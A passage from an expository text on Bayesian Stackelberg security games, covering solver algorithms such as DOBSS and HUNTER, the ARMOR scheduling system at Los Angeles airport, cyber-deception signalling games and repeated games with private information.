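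The two types provably share at most one target. A damage-seeker will attack a less valuable node only if the defender protects every more valuable node heavily enough to offset its extra value. An infiltrator doesn't care about the extra value, so he prefers the less protected node.

Their numerical example has five nodes. The table gives the percentage of her effort that the defender puts on each node when defence costs nothing, according to their formulas:

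| Node value | Damage-seeker for certain | Infiltrator for certain | α = 0.6 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 38 | 15 | 38 | 34 |
| 0.45 | 46 | 25 | 46 | 38 |
| 0.40 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 9 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 10 |

Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy set the prior α to 0.6. The defender then behaves as if she were certain of facing a damage-seeker, and the infiltrator attacks the two least valuable nodes, which she leaves undefended. If α falls below about 0.52, she starts to protect every node. As in the two-target game, her plan changes abruptly, and only at certain values of the prior. A defender whose estimate of α is near 0.52 should therefore take more care over it than one whose estimate is 0.9.

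Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy then keep α at 0.6 and raise the cost of defence from zero to a full set of prices. The defender's plan stays the same until the cost passes 24.63 per cent of those prices. Above that level, she protects only the two most valuable nodes and leaves 44 per cent of her effort unused. From about 34.6 per cent, she protects only the most valuable node, using 14 per cent of her effort. All the values, prices and probabilities in the example are assumptions.

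### When there is more than one equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, a defender can't use them to decide what to do unless she knows which one the attacker is playing. In the opening example by Liu and colleagues, with *h* = 0.3, the company gets 2 in the equilibrium with an attack and 3 or 3.5, depending on its type, in the equilibrium without one. The attacker gets 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so he prefers the first. Liu and colleagues do not choose between them.

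That example has several equilibria because its payoffs are unusual. When attacked, the low-cost company gets 1.5 if it defends and 2 if it doesn't, so it is willing to defend only if it thinks an attack is unlikely. Korzhyk and colleagues assume instead that when a target is attacked, the defender always does better and the attacker worse if it is guarded. They prove that if there is a single known type of attacker who strikes one target, the equilibria are interchangeable. The defender's strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker's from another also form an equilibrium, so the defender doesn't risk choosing the wrong one.

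The proof that the equilibria are interchangeable replaces the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. This makes the game zero-sum without changing the defender's equilibrium strategies, and zero-sum games were already known to have interchangeable equilibria. Her equilibrium strategy is also unique if the guards are identical, each can cover any one target, and there is no target where the attacker's payoff if caught equals his equilibrium payoff.

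The defender's loss can still vary between equilibria, and the informer's tips from the earlier example show how this happens when the attacker has more than one type. Suppose again that a tip raises the probability of type 1 to 0.9 and its absence lowers it to 0.6. In every equilibrium, the defender guards A whenever she has a tip and with probability 1/6 when she has none. Both types of attacker are then indifferent between the targets, and a range of attacker strategies is possible in equilibrium. At one end of the range, type 1 attacks A with probability 5/6, type 2 always attacks B, and she loses 1.125 on average. At the other, both types attack A half the time and she loses 1.5 on average, so the tips are worth nothing to her.

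Both types of attacker have an expected payoff of 1/3 throughout the range, so neither prefers one end to the other. The range exists only because the numbers happen to make type 2 exactly indifferent. If he minded arrest slightly less, only the equilibrium with the smaller loss would remain, and if he minded it slightly more, only the one with the larger loss would remain.

Modellers often rule out such borderline cases by assumption, as Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy do for most of theirs. Their infiltrator still has a range of equilibrium strategies. In the five-node example with free defence, he can put 17 to 53 per cent of his effort on the node worth 0.35 and the rest on the node worth 0.30. The defender's plan stays the same, and the expected damage varies only from about 0.344 to 0.351.

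Harsanyi (1974), in *The tracing procedure*, proposed a general way to select one equilibrium. The players begin with shared guesses about what each of them will do, and each finds the best reply to those guesses. The procedure then gradually shifts the weight from the guesses to the players' actual replies until it reaches an equilibrium. In the example with *h* = 0.3, suppose the players initially guess that the attacker attacks 20 per cent of the time and a low-cost company defends 80 per cent of the time. The best replies are for the attacker to stay away and the company to defend, which is already an equilibrium. If the guesses are instead 60 per cent and 50 per cent, the procedure leads to the equilibrium with an attack. The defender therefore needs another set of probabilities, about behaviour, and has to hope that the attacker starts from the same ones.

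## Solving the game when the defender commits first

An attacker who watches the building for enough nights will learn how often the defender guards each target, though not where she will be tonight. In effect, she commits to a plan first and he responds to it. Because he can see her plan, she does not have to guess which of several equilibria he has in mind.

A game in which one player commits to a strategy first is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in the 1930s that a firm able to commit to a production quantity gains an advantage over its competitor. The leader commits to a mixed strategy, and the follower observes it and responds. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader knows the probability of each type of follower but not which one she faces. In the security games below, the defender is the leader and the attacker is the follower.

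### The best plan to commit to

In the two-target game, let *x* again be the probability that the defender guards A, with a prior of 0.75 for type 1. Type 1 switches from A to B at *x* = 2/3 and type 2 at *x* = 1/3, so her average loss depends on *x* as follows:

| Defender guards A with probability | Type 1 goes to | Type 2 goes to | Her average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | A | A | 3(1 − *x*) |
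| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | A | B | 2.25 − 1.5*x* |
| Above 2/3 | B | B | 3*x* |

In the middle range, her loss falls as *x* rises, because three attackers in four go to A and she guards it more often. It reaches 1.25 at *x* = 2/3. Just above 2/3, type 1 also goes to B, which she seldom guards, and her loss jumps to 2.

When the defender guards A with probability exactly 2/3, a type 1 attacker gains 1/3 on average from either target, but her loss depends on which he picks. By the usual convention, an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the defender, which here is A. She can get almost the same result without the convention by guarding A slightly less often, so that he strictly prefers it. She loses 1.26 if she guards A with probability 0.66 and 1.251 at 0.666, and her loss approaches 1.25 as the probability approaches 2/3. Without the convention she would have no best plan,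 because she could always do slightly better by moving closer to 2/3. A solution that follows this convention is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

The argument assumes that the attacker sees *x* exactly. Suppose the defender guards A with probability 2/3 and each type 1 attacker watches for 200 nights. About half of them will see her at A on more than two-thirds of the nights and go to B, which raises her average loss to 1.625. If she guards A with probability 0.6 instead, only about 3 per cent will make that mistake. Her loss against the others is then 1.35, which is 0.1 more than she would lose by guarding A with probability 2/3 if every attacker saw *x* exactly.

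When both sides choose at once, the defender also guards A with probability 2/3, but she loses 1.5. In that equilibrium, a type 1 attacker goes to B one time in three, because otherwise she would stop randomising and guard A every night. A defender who has committed herself keeps randomising anyway, so a type 1 attacker can go to A every time. She will still be tempted to guard A tonight, because with type 1 always there she would lose only 0.75. If she guarded A every night and the attackers noticed, they would all go to B and she would lose 3 each time. Commitment therefore requires something that holds her to the plan, such as a schedule that a computer draws at random.

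von Stengel and Zamir (2009), in *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets*, prove that leadership never hurts in this sense: the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those she would get in the simultaneous game. The reason is simplest to see with the tie-breaking convention. She can always commit to her strategy from the simultaneous equilibrium, and the attacker's best reply, with ties in her favour, leaves her no worse off than before. The result concerns mixed strategies. If she had to commit to a single post, every attacker would go to the other one and she would lose 3.

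If the defender knew the attacker's type, she would guard A with probability 2/3 against type 1 and 1/3 against type 2, and lose 1 in either case. Knowing the type is therefore worth 0.25 a night to her when she commits first, but nothing in the simultaneous game.

In the airport example with the terminal and the depot, the guard gains from committing first because she can influence where the attack happens. If she knows she faces a saboteur, she can watch the terminal a little more than three nights in five, which leads him to attack the depot. She loses 1 from a successful attack there, instead of 4 at the terminal, and her expected loss falls from 0.8 to about 0.6.

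### Why one averaged attacker misleads

A defender in a hurry might replace the two attacker types with one whose payoffs are the averages. In the two-target game, he gains 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 from a success at A, 1.5 from a success at B, and −1 if she catches him. He is indifferent when

2.5(1 − *x*) − *x* = 1.5*x* − (1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 7/12. By the convention he goes to A, so the model predicts a loss of 3 × 5/12 = 1.25.

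The real type 1 attacker goes to A, as predicted, and she loses 1.25 on average. But type 2 goes to B, where she is only five nights in twelve, and she loses 1.75. Her true average loss is 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 1.75 = 1.375. She couldn't detect this error from the predicted loss of 1.25, because the correct plan achieves the same figure.

The error shows up in the table of complete plans, which had columns AA, AB, BA and BB. The averaged attacker's payoffs at A and B are the payoffs in columns AA and BB. Averaging therefore removes columns AB and BA and assumes that both types always go to the same target, but the real attackers follow AB.

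### One calculation for every column

In 2006, the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for finding the best commitment. It uses linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers solve even large linear programs quickly.

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala describe the method for a single type of follower in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. For each of the follower's actions, the leader solves a linear program to find the mixed strategy that would serve her best if he chose that action. Her probabilities must be nonnegative and add to 1, and none of his other actions may give him a higher payoff. She then keeps the solution with the highest payoff for her. Some of the programs have no solution, because no mixed strategy of hers would make that action a best reply.

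If the follower has several types, the leader can apply the same method to the Harsanyi-transformed table, with one linear program per column. The two-target game needs four programs. Column AA is the attacker's best reply only if *x* is at most 1/3, and the defender's smallest loss there is 2. Column AB requires *x* to be between 1/3 and 2/3 and gives a smallest loss of 1.25. Column BB requires *x* to be at least 2/3 and gives a smallest loss of 2. Column BA has no solution, because type 1 would go to B only if *x* were at least 2/3 and type 2 would go to A only if *x* were at most 1/3.

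The difficulty is the number of columns, because an attacker with *Q* actions and *L* types has *Q*ᴸ complete plans. Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe (2011), in *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, give the example of ten types with five actions each, which makes 9,765,625 columns and as many linear programs. Each program is also very large, because it has to compare its column with all the others.

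Most of this work is unnecessary. With two targets, each type switches targets at most once as *x* rises from 0 to 1. Ten types therefore divide this range into at most eleven intervals, so at most eleven of their 1,024 columns can be best replies, apart from ties. With more targets and guards, the useful columns are harder to find.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard. Letchford and colleagues studied whether an approximate answer is easier to find. They scaled the leader's payoffs so that none was negative and measured an answer by the share of the best possible payoff it secures. A crude method guarantees a share of 1/*L* on average, where *L* is the number of types. The leader picks one type at random and solves the game as if it were the only one. With probability 1/*L* she has picked the type she actually faces, and she then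 does at least as well against it as the best overall plan would.

This applies to the two-target game if the defender scores 3 for stopping an attack and 0 for failing to stop one. The best plan is then worth 3 − 1.25 = 1.75. Planning for type 1 alone also gives 1.75, and planning for type 2 alone gives 1.25, so picking one of these two plans at random averages 1.5. The method guarantees only half of 1.75, or 0.875.

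Letchford and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee the leader a substantially better share of her best possible payoff than 1/*L* in every game, even if the follower has only two actions. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and nobody has proved or disproved it. The proof starts from a hard problem, finding the largest group of points in a network such that no two are joined by a line. Each point becomes a type, and the leader cannot get two joined types to both do what she wants, so her best plan would identify the largest group.

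NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst cases, so a program may still solve a particular airport's game in a minute if it avoids listing every column of the transformed game's matrix.

### DOBSS: one block for each type

Paruchuri and colleagues built such a program in 2008 and called it DOBSS, for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability that the defender takes action *i*, and *p*ˡ the prior probability of attacker type *l*. When she takes action *i* and he takes action *j*, her payoff is *R*ˡᵢⱼ and his is *C*ˡᵢⱼ. The superscript *l* is a label and not a power. The variable *q*ˡⱼ is 1 if type *l* chooses action *j* and 0 otherwise, *a*ˡ is the highest payoff that type *l* can get, and *M* is a very large number. The problem is then:

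```
maximise     the sum, over all l, i and j, of  pˡ Rˡᵢⱼ xᵢ qˡⱼ

subject to   the xᵢ are not negative and add to 1
             for each type l, one qˡⱼ is 1 and the rest are 0
             for each type l and action j,
                  0  ≤  aˡ − (sum over i of Cˡᵢⱼ xᵢ)  ≤  (1 − qˡⱼ) M
```

The last line ensures that every type chooses its best reply. The left half requires *a*ˡ to be at least as high as type *l*'s payoff from any action. For the action the type chooses, *q*ˡⱼ is 1 and the right-hand side is 0, so its payoff must equal *a*ˡ. For the other actions, the right-hand side is *M*, which is too large to restrict anything.

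Each type has its own block of constraints, and the blocks share only the defender's probabilities *x*ᵢ. A game with ten types and five actions needs 50 yes-or-no variables, while the Harsanyi-transformed payoff matrix for the same game has 9,765,625 columns.

Paruchuri and colleagues proved that this method gives the same answer as the transformed game. Their argument is essentially the one used earlier to prove that Harsanyi's two games have the same equilibria. The attacker's payoff from a column of the transformed table is the sum of the types' payoffs weighted by their priors, so a column is his best reply exactly when every type in it chooses its own best reply. The defender's payoff is the same weighted sum in both versions, so her best plans are also the same.

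One obstacle remains. The quantity to maximise contains the products *x*ᵢ*q*ˡⱼ, and a linear program cannot multiply its variables together. Paruchuri and colleagues replaced each product with a single new variable, *z*ˡᵢⱼ, the probability that the defender takes action *i* while type *l* takes action *j*. In the two-target game, the solution looks like this:

| | Type 1 goes to A | Type 1 goes to B | Type 2 goes to A | Type 2 goes to B |
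|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Defender guards B | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

New constraints make the *z* variables behave like the products they replace. For each type, the variables add to 1 and are zero except under the action that type chooses. Each row must also have the same total for every type, here 2/3 for the first row and 1/3 for the second, because the defender must use the same plan against both types. Her loss is 0.75 × 3 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3 × 2/3 = 1.25, as before.

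The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and everything else is linear. Standard software solves these by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, such as "type 1 goes to A" and "type 1 goes to B", calculates the best result each case could give, and discards any case that cannot beat a solution already found. In the worst case, DOBSS may still have to examine *Q*ᴸ combinations of choices. But each one takes much less computation because the program never writes out the full table, and in practice the software discards most of them without examining them.

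### From fourteen types to two hundred

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on random versions of their game between a patrolling robot and a robber, averaging the results of twenty games of each size. They compared it with the method that solves one linear program per column and with a method that finds the best equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Both other methods need the transformed table, and the reported times exclude building it.

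With two houses and 14 types of robber, the table has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 columns. The older methods took about 1,000 seconds to solve this game, and DOBSS took less than 0.1. With three houses, the older methods solved games with at most seven types within the 30-minute limit, while DOBSS solved games with all 14 in under 10 seconds. With seven houses, DOBSS solved almost no game with more than eight types within the limit.

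ASAP, an earlier program from some of the same researchers, looked faster and also worked type by type, but it allowed only a limited set of probabilities. In the games with six and seven houses, it wrongly reported about a fifth of the time that no solution existed. With two and three houses, the best equilibrium of the simultaneous game was as good for the defender as the best commitment, but with four it was about 8 per cent worse.

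These times were measured on a 2008 desktop computer, and later programs overtook DOBSS within a few years. The next, HBGS by Jain and colleagues, first solves small games containing only one or a few of the types, then uses their solutions to avoid work in the full game.

If an action is never a type's best reply in the small game with that type alone, it can't be one in the full game either, so the program drops every column that includes it. With five types and ten actions each, ruling out two actions per type cuts 100,000 columns to 32,768. The small games also put an upper limit on each column's value, as the two-target game shows.

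Against type 1 alone, the defender loses at least 1 if the attacker goes to A and at least 2 if he goes to B. Against type 2 alone, she loses at least 2 if he goes to A and at least 1 if he goes to B. Her loss against both types together is at least the weighted average of these bounds, which is 1 in column AB, 1.25 in AA, 1.75 in BB and 2 in BA. HBGS tries AB first because it has the lowest bound, and finds that her actual loss there is 1.25. None of the other columns can beat that, so the program stops after one large calculation instead of four.

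In the tests, HBGS solved games with six types and 30 actions per player in an average of 231 seconds, while DOBSS took about 12,600. HBGS also solved games with 50 types and five actions in about 55 minutes, while the other methods could not solve games with more than 20 types in 24 hours. Accepting a slightly worse answer saved more time. In games with six types, 50 actions and payoffs of up to 100, HBGS took over 12 hours to find the exact answer but only 52 minutes when it could stop within 5 points of it. The plans found this way were less than 2 per cent worse than the best.

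The defender's options can also multiply quickly. Jain and colleagues count about 17 trillion ways to assign ten air marshals to 100 flights, too many for a computer to hold in memory. They adapted their method to start with a few assignments and add others only if they would improve the plan. The adapted method took less than five hours on a problem with five attacker types and 70 flights.

Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, went further with a program called HUNTER. It gets its limits from a relaxed problem, a version of the game that is slightly too favourable to the defender but much easier to solve. As *x* rises, her loss from type 1 falls from 3 to 1 at *x* = 2/3, then jumps to 2 and climbs back to 3 at *x* = 1. The relaxed problem replaces the jump and the climb with a straight line from 1 at *x* = 2/3 to 3 at *x* = 1, so it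 never overstates her loss. It does the same in reverse for type 2, whose curve jumps at *x* = 1/3.

The weighted sum of the two smoothed curves has its lowest point, 1.25, at *x* = 2/3. HUNTER then checks how the real attackers would respond to that plan and finds a true loss of 1.25. Because the two figures match, no other plan can be better and the search ends. When they differ, HUNTER picks the attacker type whose choice is most uncertain in the relaxed solution and splits the problem according to what that type does. In Yin and Tambe's own example, a single split is enough.

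HUNTER solved games with 50 types and five actions in 17.7 seconds on average, and games with 200 types in about 19 minutes. The 200-type games have about 6 × 10¹³⁹ columns, and HUNTER examined about 5,300 cases. In the same tests, neither HBGS nor DOBSS could solve a game with 50 types within an hour, although Jain and colleagues had reported a time of 55 minutes for HBGS. Yin and Tambe attribute the difference to the optimisation software, since they used CPLEX and Jain and colleagues used GLPK. Running times from different papers are therefore a poor guide to which method is faster.

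The extra capacity lets a defender allow for attackers who misjudge her. A type 1 attacker who overestimates *x* by 0.05 switches to B when the true value is about 0.617, as would an accurate observer with slightly different payoffs. Yin and Tambe therefore treat each possible mistake as another type. They drew 100 random combinations of errors in what the attacker saw and in how the defender carried out her plan, then solved the resulting game. In all 30 test games, each with five targets and one guard, their plans beat those from two methods designed to withstand such errors, though the average gain was under one point on a payoff scale from −100 to 100.

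### Telling the attacker something

In *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Xu, Freeman and colleagues let the defender commit to a patrol and also to sending each type of attacker a message that depends on what she is actually doing. On a railway, for example, a fare dodger's type might be the station where he boards, and the operator can make a different announcement at each station.

In one example, a large company has one research team and faces a start-up that will work on either product 1, with probability 0.55, or product 2. The company wants to scare the start-up off. A start-up with product 1 stays out if it believes there is at least a 2/3 chance that the team is working on that product. For product 2, a chance of 1/2 is enough. The company cannot meet both conditions, so without messages the best it can do is scare off a start-up with product 1, which succeeds with probability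 0.55.

Suppose it assigns the team to either product with equal probability and tells the second type nothing. That type then stays out. The first type gets a warning whenever the team is on product 1 and half the time when it is on product 2. A start-up that hears the warning puts 2/3 on product 1 and stays out, and this happens three-quarters of the time. The company's chance of success rises to 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 = 0.86. (Xu and colleagues print 0.875, which is the figure for two equally likely types.)

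Sending messages to the attacker does not help the defender in the two-target game. Messages let her split her plan, separately for each attacker type, into several plans that the attacker believes at different times. HUNTER's relaxed problem allows exactly the same splitting, and its answer is 1.25, which she already gets without messages.

In general games, letting the leader send messages makes her best plan easier to compute. Xu and colleagues prove that one linear program of moderate size then finds it, however many types there are. In security games with many guards, the possible arrangements are too numerous to list, and the problem is NP-hard again. The leader also gains nothing from sending a message if every type hears the same one.

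### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Before 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport often moved their vehicle checkpoints in a predictable way from week to week, according to Security Management's *software randomizes airport patrols* (2008). Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police who also worked at a university centre for research on terrorism, saw that the work on Stackelberg games applied to his force. This led to ARMOR, the airport's scheduling program, which uses DOBSS to choose its plans.

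Pita and colleagues model the airport's security as a game. For the checkpoints, the police choose which combination of inbound roads to watch, and each attacker type chooses a road or stays away. For the dog patrols, the targets are the eight terminals, and the police have up to 784 possible actions.

Each payoff combined judgements about the chance that a checkpoint would catch an attacker on a given road, the damage he could do by that route, and his type. Heavy traffic lowers the chance of catching him, and some roads lead to more valuable targets. The police also supplied information used to set the number of types and their probabilities. Pita and colleagues give the example of a 20 per cent chance of a well-financed attacker and an 80 per cent chance of an amateur. The airport keeps the real figures secret.

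Suppose the police have two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and A and B lead to much more valuable targets than C. DOBSS might assign a probability of 70 per cent to watching A and B, and 15 per cent to each of the other pairs. ARMOR then draws a pair at random for each time slot and enters it in a calendar. It schedules dog patrols in the terminals the same way. In tests on a week of real dog-patrol games with four attacker types, DOBSS could solve each game in under 80 seconds. The method that solves one linear program per column could not handle more than two types in 20 minutes.

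Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint when they have information that the program lacks, but each change weakens the commitment. If they forbid road C in the example, the police will be at A and B every time, and an observer can rely on it. ARMOR therefore warns officers when they force a combination that the plan makes very unlikely or forbid one that it makes very likely, but it leaves the decision to them. The first dog schedules dictated the patrols in too much detail, and the officers preferred a looser version that left them room to respond to events.

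Pita and colleagues first evaluated ARMOR by comparing the calculated payoffs of its plans with those of spreading resources evenly at random. With one checkpoint and two attacker types, in proportions of 10 and 90 per cent, the police's expected payoff was −1.72 with ARMOR and −2.11 with even spreading. On one Friday, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR had an expected payoff of 1.37, compared with −1.47 for six teams spread evenly. An even split also does worse in the two-target game, with a loss of 1.5 instead of 1.25.

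These comparisons use the model's own payoffs and assume that attackers respond as the model predicts. Under those assumptions, the best plan can never do worse than one that spreads the same resources evenly, so the police can learn only from the size of the difference, which is only as reliable as the payoffs. When Pita and colleagues varied the probability of each of two attacker types between 0.1 and 0.9, the best way to place two checkpoints did not change, whereas in the two-target game the best plan changes at a probability of 0.5.

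They then compared the police's use of five checkpoints in the same shift over two weeks. Checkpoint 2's share of placements rose from about 5 per cent in the first week to 24 per cent in the second, and checkpoint 4's rose from zero to 14 per cent. The percentages correspond to 21 placements a week, so random draws from a single plan could easily vary this much. The changes confirm that the schedule was hard to predict, and suggest that an attacker who watched for a week or two would have only a rough idea of the plan that the model assumes he knows exactly.

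The police were pleased with ARMOR and told the researchers that it saved them scheduling work. They said they had previously alternated checkpoints, and that checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR had led to several arrests, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. The evaluation gives no arrest rate from before ARMOR or from a similar period without it, so it cannot show whether the old schedule would have caught the same people.

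Prevented attacks are even harder to count. ARMOR may have led someone to decide against an attack or to attack somewhere else, and neither would appear in the airport's records. When attacks are rare, even a long period without one is only weak evidence that a new schedule has worked. If an airport could expect one serious attempt every ten years, and a new schedule halved that rate, the chance of a decade without an attempt would rise from about 37 to 61 per cent.

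## Revising the probabilities as attacks are observed

The plans described so far rest on probabilities that the defender sets before anyone attacks. Once attacks begin, she can use them as evidence to revise those probabilities. What she can learn depends on how often Nature moves. If Nature draws one attacker who keeps coming back, she can try to learn his type. If Nature draws a new attacker every night, she learns little about tomorrow's attacker from tonight's, but she can use the record of attacks to estimate how common each type is. Only an attacker who comes back has a reason to mislead her.

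### Updating on an alarm

Suppose a company thinks that a network user is malicious with probability 0.1. A detector raises an alarm on 90 per cent of days if the user is malicious and on 20 per cent of days if the user is ordinary. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

P(malicious | alarm) = P(malicious) × P(alarm | malicious) / P(alarm)

Either an attacker or a legitimate user can trigger an alarm, so P(alarm) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. After one alarm, the probability that the user is an attacker is 0.09/0.27 = 1/3. This is the prior for the next day, and a second alarm raises it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.133) = 9/13, or about 0.69.

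Working in odds is simpler, as with the informer's tips. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so two alarms in a row raise them from 1:9 to 1:2 and then to 9:4. Each quiet day multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. One alarm followed by one quiet day leaves a probability of 1/17 that the user is malicious, which is lower than the 0.1 the company started with.

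As with the two informers, a second alarm counts in full only if it does not repeat the first. If an ordinary user sets off the detector every day by running the same unusual program, each later alarm counts for less.

On average, the company expects its belief to stay the same. It expects an alarm with probability 0.27, which would take the belief to 1/3, and a quiet day with probability 0.73, which would take it to 1/73. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1, the prior. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

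### When the attacker chooses the evidence

Unlike the detector, whose alarm rates are fixed, an attacker chooses his own targets. Suppose the same attacker attacks on two nights in the two-target game, and the defender commits to a plan each night. On the first night she guards A with probability 2/3, as before, and expects type 1 to attack A and type 2 to attack B. If the attacker chooses B, she concludes that he is type 2 and guards A with probability 1/3 on the second night.

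A type 1 attacker can exploit this. On the first night both targets give him an expected payoff of 1/3, so he loses nothing by attacking B. On the second night he attacks A, which she now seldom guards, and expects 3 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 5/3 instead of 1/3. Her expected loss against him is 2 on each night instead of 1.

Her arithmetic was correct, but she used the wrong likelihood because she assumed that type 1 never attacks B. If every type 1 attacker goes to B on the first night, as every type 2 attacker does, the attack leaves the probability of type 1 at 0.75. She should then guard A with probability 2/3 again, and a type 1 attacker gains nothing from the deception. To apply Bayes' rule, she needs the probability that each type takes each action, which depends on what each type expects her to infer.

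A perfect Bayesian equilibrium deals with both sides of this problem at once. It consists of a strategy for every type of every player, together with the beliefs that each player holds at each point in the game. It must satisfy two conditions:

- At every point, each player's strategy gives him the highest expected payoff from there on, given his beliefs and the other players' strategies.
- Beliefs follow from the prior by Bayes' rule, using the probabilities in the equilibrium strategies themselves, wherever those strategies give what has happened a positive probability.

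If something happens that the strategies rule out, Bayes' rule would divide by zero, and the definition allows any belief.

The simplest setting for this is a signalling game, in which one player knows his type and acts, and the other sees the action and responds. Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, describe a user who may ask for higher privileges on a computer system and a defender who permits or restricts the request. They leave the payoffs as symbols. With illustrative numbers, the defender's first, they might be:

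| | Defender permits | Defender restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user asks | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Attacker asks | −4, 4 | 2, −2 |

If a user does not ask, both sides get 0. The defender does better to permit a request if she thinks the probability that it comes from an attacker is below 1/4. If her prior probability of facing an attacker is 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which both types ask and she permits. Game theorists call this pooling, because both types do the same thing, and a request leaves her probability at 0.1. A separating equilibrium, in which only ordinary users ask, is impossible, because she would permit every request and an attacker would then ask too.

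Suppose an alarm has raised the probability to 1/3, and the user knows it. If both types asked, she would restrict them, so an ordinary user does better not to ask. She would also restrict them if only attackers asked, so in equilibrium nobody asks. The alarm has therefore stopped the ordinary user's work as well as the attacker's.

Because beliefs after an impossible event can be chosen freely, the game also has an odd equilibrium at the original prior of 0.1. Nobody makes a request, because the defender would assume that anyone who did was an attacker, so her belief is never contradicted. A defender who solves such a game therefore has to check whether she would actually hold the beliefs that the equilibrium assigns to her after unexpected events.

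### An intruder who moves in stages

Huang and Zhu's main model concerns advanced persistent threats, in which well-resourced hackers move slowly through a network and behave like ordinary users until they reach their target. Nature draws the user's type once, and also draws the defender's, because an attacker may not know how well trained she is or how good her equipment is. Both players see all past actions and update their beliefs about each other after every stage. Each maximises the total payoff across all stages, so an attacker may give up an early gain to avoid suspicion.

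The example has three stages. First, the user emails an employee, the chief executive or an avatar, an invented member of staff whose profile the defender has put online. The defender can install protective software on the employee's computer or the chief executive's, but not both. An ordinary user never emails the avatar, so an email to it raises the probability that the user is an attacker to 1. It also leads the attacker to a honeypot, a decoy system with nothing of value in it. In the second stage, the user may ask for higher privileges. In the third, the user may use them to reach the sensors of a simulated chemical plant, where false readings can spoil the product or shut the plant down, and the defender decides whether to pay for monitoring.

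The beliefs at each stage depend on the strategies used earlier, so they have to be computed forwards from the prior. The best strategy at each stage also depends on what each position will be worth later, so strategies have to be computed backwards from the last stage. Because each calculation needs the result of the other, Huang and Zhu guess the beliefs, solve backwards for the strategies, update the beliefs forwards, and repeat until neither changes. They prove that, for given beliefs, the strategies at each stage can be found by solving a bilinear program, an optimization problem that includes products of two variables.

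Huang and Zhu conclude that no equilibrium exists if their repeated search does not converge. That is too strong, since it may have missed an equilibrium that exists. In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note that their similar game always has an equilibrium because the players have finitely many actions. Huang and Zhu also let strategies depend only on the current state of the system, not its full history, which could rule out some equilibria.

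Huang and Zhu do not compute an equilibrium for the three-stage example, so it shows a method but does not estimate how much loss the method prevents. They also expect the defender's belief to become steadily more accurate as she sees more actions, but this holds only when the types act differently. If an attacker copies ordinary users perfectly until the last stage, the defender learns nothing about his type from the earlier stages.

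One of the exercises in their chapter shows that information can even hurt the player who has it. Two situations are equally likely, and each player has two actions. If neither player knows which situation they are in, each can expect 18.5 in equilibrium. If player 1 alone knows, and player 2 knows that he knows, player 1 expects only 12. In one of the situations he is now tempted to take an action that would leave player 2 with 4, and player 2 protects himself with a choice that costs player 1 more. (The comparison takes the better of two equilibria for player 1 in the uninformed game, where player 2 is indifferent between his actions.)

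### How long a secret keeps its value

In a zero-sum game, private information never lowers the value of the game to the player who has it, because he can always act as if he did not know it. If he uses it, though, his actions reveal it to his opponent. Aumann and Maschler, in their arms-control reports, worked out how he should balance using the information against concealing it over many rounds.

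Suppose a spy wants a file that is in one of two rooms, A or B, each with probability 1/2. He knows which room it is, and the guard does not. Each night he enters one room and she guards one. He gains 1, and she loses 1, if he enters the room he wants while she is at the other. In every other case both get 0. The next morning she learns which room he entered, but not whether it was the one he wanted. The table gives his payoffs:

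| | Guard is at B | Guard is at A |
|---|---|---|
| File in A, spy enters A | 1 | 0 |
| File in A, spy enters B | 0 | 0 |
| File in B, spy enters A | 0 | 0 |
| File in B, spy enters B | 0 | 1 |

The upper two rows form the matrix diag(1, 0) and the lower two form diag(0, 1), so this is one of Aumann and Maschler's examples. On a single night, he should go to the room he wants. She doesn't know which room that is, so he succeeds half the time and his expected payoff is 1/2.

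If he goes to the room he wants every night, she learns from his first visit which room that is and stays there, so he gets nothing from then on. Over 100 nights his average is 0.005. He does much better if he ignores what he knows and tosses a coin every night to choose a room. He then enters the right room half the time, finds it unguarded half of those times, and averages 1/4 a night, however many nights he plays.

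To state the general result, let *p* be the probability that the guard gives to the file being in A, and let *u*(*p*) be the value of one round to the spy if he makes no use of his information. Entering A is then worth *p* to him if she is at B, and entering B is worth 1 − *p* if she is at A. She makes the two equally attractive by guarding A with probability *p*, so

*u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*),

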